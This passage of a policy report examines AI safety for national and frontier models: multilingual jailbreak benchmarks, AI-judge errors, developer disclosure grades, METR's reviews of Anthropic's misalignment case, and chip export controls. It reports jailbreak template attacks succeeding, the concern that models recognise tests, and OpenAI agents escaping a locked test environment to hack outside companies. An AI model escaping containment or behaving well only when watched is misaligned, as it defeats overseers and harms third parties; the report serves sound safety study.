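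English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model's rate of acceptable answers was about 8 percentage points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other model's was 14 points lower. With 148 privacy prompts, the 8-point gap could be due to chance, especially since it compares English with the best of several languages.

The institutes found a smaller gap between English and other languages than Choi and colleagues found for many frontier models, but the two studies measured different things. The institutes' prompts included many ordinary harmful requests and some harmless ones, while Choi and colleagues used only attacks that had already worked on another model. A foreign model might therefore be reasonably safe for most Kenyan users and still easy for a determined Kenyan criminal to misuse.

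The institutes also compared the native speakers' verdicts with those of an AI judge, because hiring people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

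This affects the larger study, which also relied on an AI judge. The judge agreed with people on 82.9% of a sample of jailbreak answers. Choi and colleagues simulated random errors in its verdicts and found that the ranking of models barely changed. But if a judge consistently misses harmful answers in one language, models tested in that language will look safer than they are.

### When governments test their own models

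The joint exercise is of little use to anyone choosing between the two models, because the institutes published their results as "Model A" and "Model B". A French official can't tell from the report whether Mistral's model did better, even though France and the EU took part and Mistral is the EU's best-known AI company. The institutes' stated aim was to improve testing methods, so they may have accepted anonymity to secure cooperation. Anonymity also spared Mistral possible embarrassment.

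South Korea is a more encouraging example. *XL-SafetyBench* has two authors from the country's AI Safety Institute. The three Korean models it tested came from the government's own model programme, and it reports that attacks on one of them worked 90% of the time. This is mild evidence against the idea that a state will hide the faults of a model it has paid for. But the models were already public when they were tested. A regulator delaying the launch of a state-backed model for safety reasons would be much stronger evidence.

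### What developers disclose

Tests by outsiders show how a released model behaves, but not what its developer checked beforehand or who could have stopped the release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers some of what these tests miss. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey. Seven independent experts then graded the companies.

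The table shows some of the results, with the two highest-graded companies and xAI for comparison.

| Company and model | Country | Overall grade | Published safety framework | Testing for biological and chemical risks | Testing for hacking risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | C+ | Yes | Described | Described |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | United States | C | Yes | Described | Described |
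| xAI, Grok 4.1 | United States | F | Yes | Described | Described |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | China | D- | No | No details | A capability score only |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | China | D- | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | China | F | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | France | F | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding which risks to test for and what to do if a model is dangerous. Mistral has none, did not answer the survey and came last overall. The institute contrasts this with the EU's leading role in AI regulation. Mistral released a newer model in the autumn, after the index came out.

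"Not mentioned" means that the institute found no public record of a test. The company may still have run one, and the institute warns that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. This matters particularly for China, where developers of public AI services have to pass security assessments and file information with regulators. Alibaba could have given officials a report that was never published. However, the institute notes that no binding national rule in China specifically covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, so such a report might not discuss them.

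The index gives less detail on safety testing by outsiders before release. It finds that Mistral and the three Chinese companies offer little or nothing to assess on testing of any kind, and it gives all four an F for testing. Incident reporting is part of a broader grade for openness, on which Mistral and DeepSeek got a D-. That grade alone doesn't show whether either company would tell a government about a serious accident.

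Disclosure is also an imperfect guide to how a model behaves. Alibaba got an F for risk assessment and OpenAI a C+, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5 resisted the attacks in *XL-SafetyBench* much better than GPT-5.4 did. Mistral did very badly on both measures. The reviewers also graded companies on matters other than testing, such as military work, lobbying and whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could run excellent tests and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

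Most national projects aren't in the index. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, so it left out every developer in South Korea, India, the UAE, Switzerland and Singapore. It didn't look for safety reports from LG or Sarvam, so the absence of these companies from the index is neither a failing grade nor evidence that the reports don't exist.

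The gaps are easier to see for particular models:

| Model | Country | In the *AI Safety Index*? | In *XL-SafetyBench*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Yes | Yes |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | No | Yes |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | No | Yes |
| Solar Open | South Korea | No | Yes |
| Sarvam-105B | India | No | Yes |
| Falcon-H1 | UAE | No | Yes |
| Apertus | Switzerland | No | No |
| SEA-LION v4 | Singapore | No | No |

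Only Mistral Large 3 has both a comparative review of its developer's disclosures and a comparative jailbreak test. The three Korean teams have released new models since their jailbreak tests, so those results describe an earlier generation. An updated model could be safer or less safe, and a customer can't tell which without a new test.

A government could fill many of these gaps cheaply by making disclosure a condition of funding. It could ask each developer for its safety report, its tests for dangerous capabilities, the names of outside testers, its risk framework and its procedure for reporting incidents. A developer would have to write "not done" for anything it had not done, so outsiders could tell missing work from documents they had failed to find.

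### The standard at the frontier

National developers look bad partly because the leading American companies publish so much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, meaning the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It breaks the argument that this risk is low into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

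METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

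The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

METR had much more access for its later work, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, but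 readers must trust METR's judgement on the evidence they can't see.

Other leading companies have similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety tests. Some developers pay the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time, so that testing couldn't have prevented an accident during that period.

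Safety testing at the leading companies is therefore a low standard in absolute terms, but these companies still disclose enough for outsiders to criticise it. METR could challenge Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down, which a customer can't do when a developer publishes nothing.

National projects don't all need a 60-page argument about misalignment. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and that reason applies even more strongly to a small language model that is years behind Claude. Its developer could run a few standard tests of biology and hacking skills, show that the model scores well below others that experts have already examined, and do little more. A model with extra training in one of these areas would need more than this, because it could be dangerous there despite a low general score.

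This argument gets weaker as national models improve, and it never applied to ordinary harms. A model doesn't need to be at the frontier to explain how to commit rental fraud or give a suicidal teenager harmful advice. For most national models today, testing for jailbreaks and everyday mistakes in the local language is probably more urgent than testing for catastrophic risks.

### What a small test can prove

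These everyday tests don't have to be large to be useful, but people easily read too much into them. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, and testers try $n$ independent requests. The chance that they see no failures is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent requests is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. So if testers see no failures in 300 requests, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. For $n$ requests with no failures, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

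The last column shows what the limit would mean for a public service that handles a million requests a year.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures a year that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

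A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore good evidence that a model isn't terrible, but it can't show that failures are rare enough for a hospital. The same limit applies to each group the testers want to draw conclusions about. If an Indian agency splits 300 questions evenly among ten languages, it has only 30 for each, and a perfect score in Tamil would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

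The calculation covers only requests like those in the test. In the study by Chae and colleagues, Qwen2 72B refused all ten plain harmful requests, but when the researchers put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, 461 of the 750 attempts worked. Testers could have tried any number of plain requests and learned almost nothing about how the model handles disguised ones.

The trials also have to be independent, and 750 versions of ten requests are not. If a model is willing to discuss a topic, it may do so in many of the 75 versions. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size,

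$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each request and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 750 trials would be worth only about 47 independent ones. The difference between the Nordic model and Llama 3 8B is large enough to survive this adjustment, but some of the smaller differences in that study are not. A tester with a limited budget should usually write more requests instead of more versions of the same ones.

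A low average failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing for misuse therefore needs skilled people who look for weaknesses, and counting failures on a fixed list of requests can't replace them.

Random sampling works well for finding ordinary mistakes. A benefits office could draw 300 real questions from its records, remove the personal details and have experienced staff check the model's answers. At five minutes per answer, the check would take 25 hours. The office would need to repeat it after each significant update to the model, because the new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

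## Whether dependence on a few suppliers can make AI safer

Chips give governments a chance to act before a model is trained, whereas safety tests examine it afterward. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies can make good ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Governments could therefore track who is able to train large models, attach safety conditions to the supply of chips, and check that other countries are keeping an agreement to slow down or stop AI development.

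Self-sufficiency would remove most of that leverage. A country with its own chip factories could build a cluster without the chips appearing in any foreign company's sales records, and nobody abroad could cut off its chip supply. On this view, the dependence that sovereignty advocates want to end gives other countries one of the few practical ways to restrain a reckless developer abroad.

A weakness of this argument is that the country with the most power over chip supply, the United States, also develops the most capable models. Its controls can hold back countries that are behind it, but they don't restrain its own leading companies. Either Washington would have to restrain those companies itself, or Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to threaten to cut off supplies to a country they rely on for their defence.

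### What governments can do with chips

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences | In force in the United States |
| Reporting of large clusters | The US requirement lapsed in 2025; the EU requires notice of large models |
| Conditions on cloud access | US rule issued in November, with a deadline in February 2027 |
| Location checks on chips | A bill in Congress |
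| Verification of an international agreement | A proposal |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign customers can buy the best American accelerators. Since November 2023, its rules have depended on where a buyer's parent company is based as well as where the buyer is, so a supplier needs a licence to sell to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, as Greenberg Traurig explains. Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries without a licence.

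A licence can carry almost any condition. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of the H200, an improved version of the H100 chip. Its notice in the Federal Register requires exporters to certify that American buyers have enough chips, that the sale won't use up factory capacity needed to supply them, and that the recipient has adequate security. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data centre services company Introl, also lists a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. None of these conditions requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

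An earlier rule came closer to using dependence on suppliers to make AI safer. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, buyers could get large clusters and the most advanced American models if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

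Suppliers' sales records make it easier to check what companies report about their AI clusters and models, because a company that has bought 100,000 accelerators can't plausibly claim to have trained nothing large. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. A gigafactory full of H100s would pass that threshold in about three days.

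A laboratory that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in another country. The bureau announced a rule against this on 16 November 2026. The rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's findings. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres, chip factories and exporters must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

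Control over cloud computing could be the most useful mechanism for safety, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and can stop the job. A company that sells chips loses control of them on delivery. So far the rule excludes cloud customers from certain countries, whatever their safety record.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill, would require exported chips to have a way of showing where they are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip.

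Location signals can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes $t$ seconds must come from a distance of at most

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometres}.$$

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Smugglers could delay the reply but couldn't speed it up. They might try to copy the chip's secret key to a machine in Singapore, so the chip would have to protect that key well. They could also disconnect the chip, and the seller would then know it was missing but not where it was.

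The American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, but the requirements do seem physically feasible.

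Inspections need no new technology. If a buyer had diverted 1% of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who looked for 300 of them at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. But the inspector would have to arrive unannounced. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which could give a buyer time to move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to prevent this.

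**Verification.** Governments that agreed to limit training could combine these tools:

1. Analysts estimate how many accelerators exist from the output of TSMC and the memory makers.
2. Owners declare where their accelerators are.
3. Inspectors check a random sample.
4. Inspectors or monitoring equipment check what the accelerators are doing.

Nvidia is expected to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so an error of just 1% in counting chips could hide the equivalent of 230,000, about as much computing power as a European gigafactory with B200s. Checking what the chips are used for is even harder. Training has traditionally needed much heavier traffic between racks than inference, but developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of practice answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

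### The proposals to slow down

Interest in such tools grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

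The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Companies want outside help because they face the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in Axios's headline. All of them might prefer a slower race, but a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to the others, so each needs a way to know that its rivals have slowed down too.

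AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could start pacing AI development without waiting for an international deal. One of its options would make each leading company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would enforce the split. Records of chip sales couldn't replace the auditors, since the same chips can do all three kinds of work.

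The group also argues that an American slowdown would slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. If so, China's dependence on American research also restrains its progress, and this restraint doesn't rely on export licensing. The effect would shrink as Chinese laboratories did more original work.

Amodei has made the most prominent proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, for democracies to agree on limits, and for an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a US law that would require companies to assess their risks, accept outside tests and admit the evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before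 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep chip export controls during talks with China. His company, Anthropic, had sounded more open to a pause in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes the company's appeal for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow AI development.

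Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a cold reception outside Anthropic. Amodei himself said in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Some critics who favour regulation had a similar worry about his September plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

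The charge has some merit. Anthropic can easily afford audits and resident evaluators, but a small rival might not be able to, and a speed limit would tend to keep the companies in their current order. However, the waiting period would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and the government would hold the power to block training. Congress could solve much of the problem by exempting small developers and letting an independent agency set the thresholds. That wouldn't help other countries, which would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

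### Did chip controls slow China?

Chip controls have probably slowed China's access to computing power and encouraged it to replace foreign suppliers. The slowdown is easier to see. Huawei's chip output in 2026, adjusted for performance, is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and in Introl's reading of the available data, the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China.

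But Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. A country can apparently stay fairly close to the frontier with far less computing power by using it efficiently, distilling foreign models and getting restricted chips in other ways. The controls may therefore limit how many users China can serve and experiments it can run more than how capable its best model is. That would still be a real constraint, but it would do less to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach than some people hoped.

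China has also been replacing foreign suppliers faster during the same years. Domestic suppliers' share of equipment sales to Chinese chip factories more than tripled between 2022, when the United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips, and 2025. The controls brought Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and brought Chinese toolmakers orders from factories that could no longer buy everything abroad. However, Beijing had been pursuing self-reliance since 2006, so some of this would have happened anyway. We can't tell from these trends how much each cause contributed without a credible estimate of what China would have built if it had still been able to buy the best chips.

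Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026. CyberScoop also cites reports linking the Singapore company Megaspeed to $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. If governments can lose track of a million accelerators, chips are harder to count than people assume when they argue that dependence on a few suppliers makes AI safer.

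More efficient training gradually weakens chip controls. If the number of chips needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years and 400 in five. Inspectors might still find every cluster large enough to train a frontier model, but they would miss many smaller ones that could reproduce an older, dangerous model. Chip controls can delay the spread of such a capability for a few years, which is useful only if defenders prepare in the meantime.

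Strict controls also eliminate the leverage they depend on, because a supplier can attach conditions to next year's chips only if the buyer expects to receive them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia ended its sales to China in November. The US government can still try to keep chips out, but it can't threaten to end those sales to win safety commitments from Chinese laboratories. Continued sales would preserve the threat but would also give those laboratories more computing power.

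### Safety leverage and trade leverage

A government can use the same licence to demand safety tests, a better trade deal or a share of the revenue. American policy has mixed these aims. The January rule came with a tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the November restrictions then came as President Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping. A foreign buyer could easily suspect that these restrictions were a bargaining move, though the timing doesn't prove it.

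These suspicions matter because a condition on chip sales works only if the buyer believes that complying will secure its supply. In less than two years, the United States adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, abandoned it, allowed H200 sales to China and tightened its rules again. A government that spent heavily to meet the safety conditions of early 2025 would have gained little from doing so.

China now wants similar powers. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for defence and other highly sensitive uses. It could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen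 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft also covers designs for stacked AI chips, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

The commerce ministry gave safety as one of its reasons for the proposed export controls, including "ensuring that AI remains under human control". Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. A size limit is a crude safety measure because a developer could stay just below it, at 1.9 trillion parameters, though the separate test for leading capabilities might still cover such a model.

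Some countries see Chinese open-weight models as protection against an American cut-off, but China's draft export rules could weaken that protection. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through online interfaces. They would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. A ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it, but exporting its successor might require Beijing's approval. Online access would remain free of controls, but a government can end such access within hours, as the US order in June showed.

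China's controls are still a draft, but *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement.

### How stable is dependence between the United States and China?

On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths and batteries, which a spokesman presented partly as a response, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The United States then suspended its rule for one year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its main measures as well.

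This is some evidence that mutual dependence discourages a complete break. Each government could hurt the other within weeks, and both would need years to replace what they imported. But the law firm Pillsbury told companies to prepare for the Chinese controls to return.

The balance could easily shift, because both countries are trying to end their dependence. China is building lithography machines and memory factories, while the United States is looking for minerals outside China. A government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it while it still can. The newsletter Sinocism judged that China had "escalation dominance" in rare earths, while the United States had real leverage that it had been unwilling to use. If both governments believe they would win the next dispute, dependence won't hold them back much.

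Each dependence also gives a rival something to attack. Clancy and Naugle's model of competition between states includes efforts to degrade an adversary's supply of accelerators, electricity, water and skilled workers, and they cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example. The model doesn't estimate how likely such attacks are, but having only a few large data centres makes them easy to target as well as easy to count.

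So far, mutual dependence has restrained trade measures more clearly than dangerous AI development. Chan reports that the two governments have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Neither appears to have brought this about by threatening to withhold chips or minerals. Their common interest in avoiding an accident would remain even if both became self-sufficient.

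### Do dependent states get a say?

Most countries that depend on American chips have had little influence over the conditions of sale. The November rule requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would end up elsewhere. He may be right, especially about Singapore and Malaysia. But his department issued the rule without prior notice or a chance to comment. SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled.

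Singapore has done a lot for AI safety, including taking part in the joint testing exercise in ten languages and funding models for the region. This work did not visibly protect it from the new licence requirement, which seems to depend more on whether a country is near a smuggling route than on its reputation for careful testing.

Countries that control a chokepoint of their own have a little more influence. The Netherlands, for example, can lobby Washington over the MATCH Act. But it is bargaining over how much it will have to restrict its own company, ASML, not over which AI systems are too dangerous to build.

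A coalition could give dependent states more influence, depending on its terms. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha summarises Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate on chip access, export controls and safety standards. A country that opened its large clusters to inspection could ask for a guaranteed supply of chips, a vote on safety thresholds and an independent hearing before any cut-off. The United States would lose some freedom to use chips in trade disputes, which is probably why it has offered no such terms. In return, it would get inspectors into foreign data centres and give its customers a reason to stay in a system where others can see what they are building.
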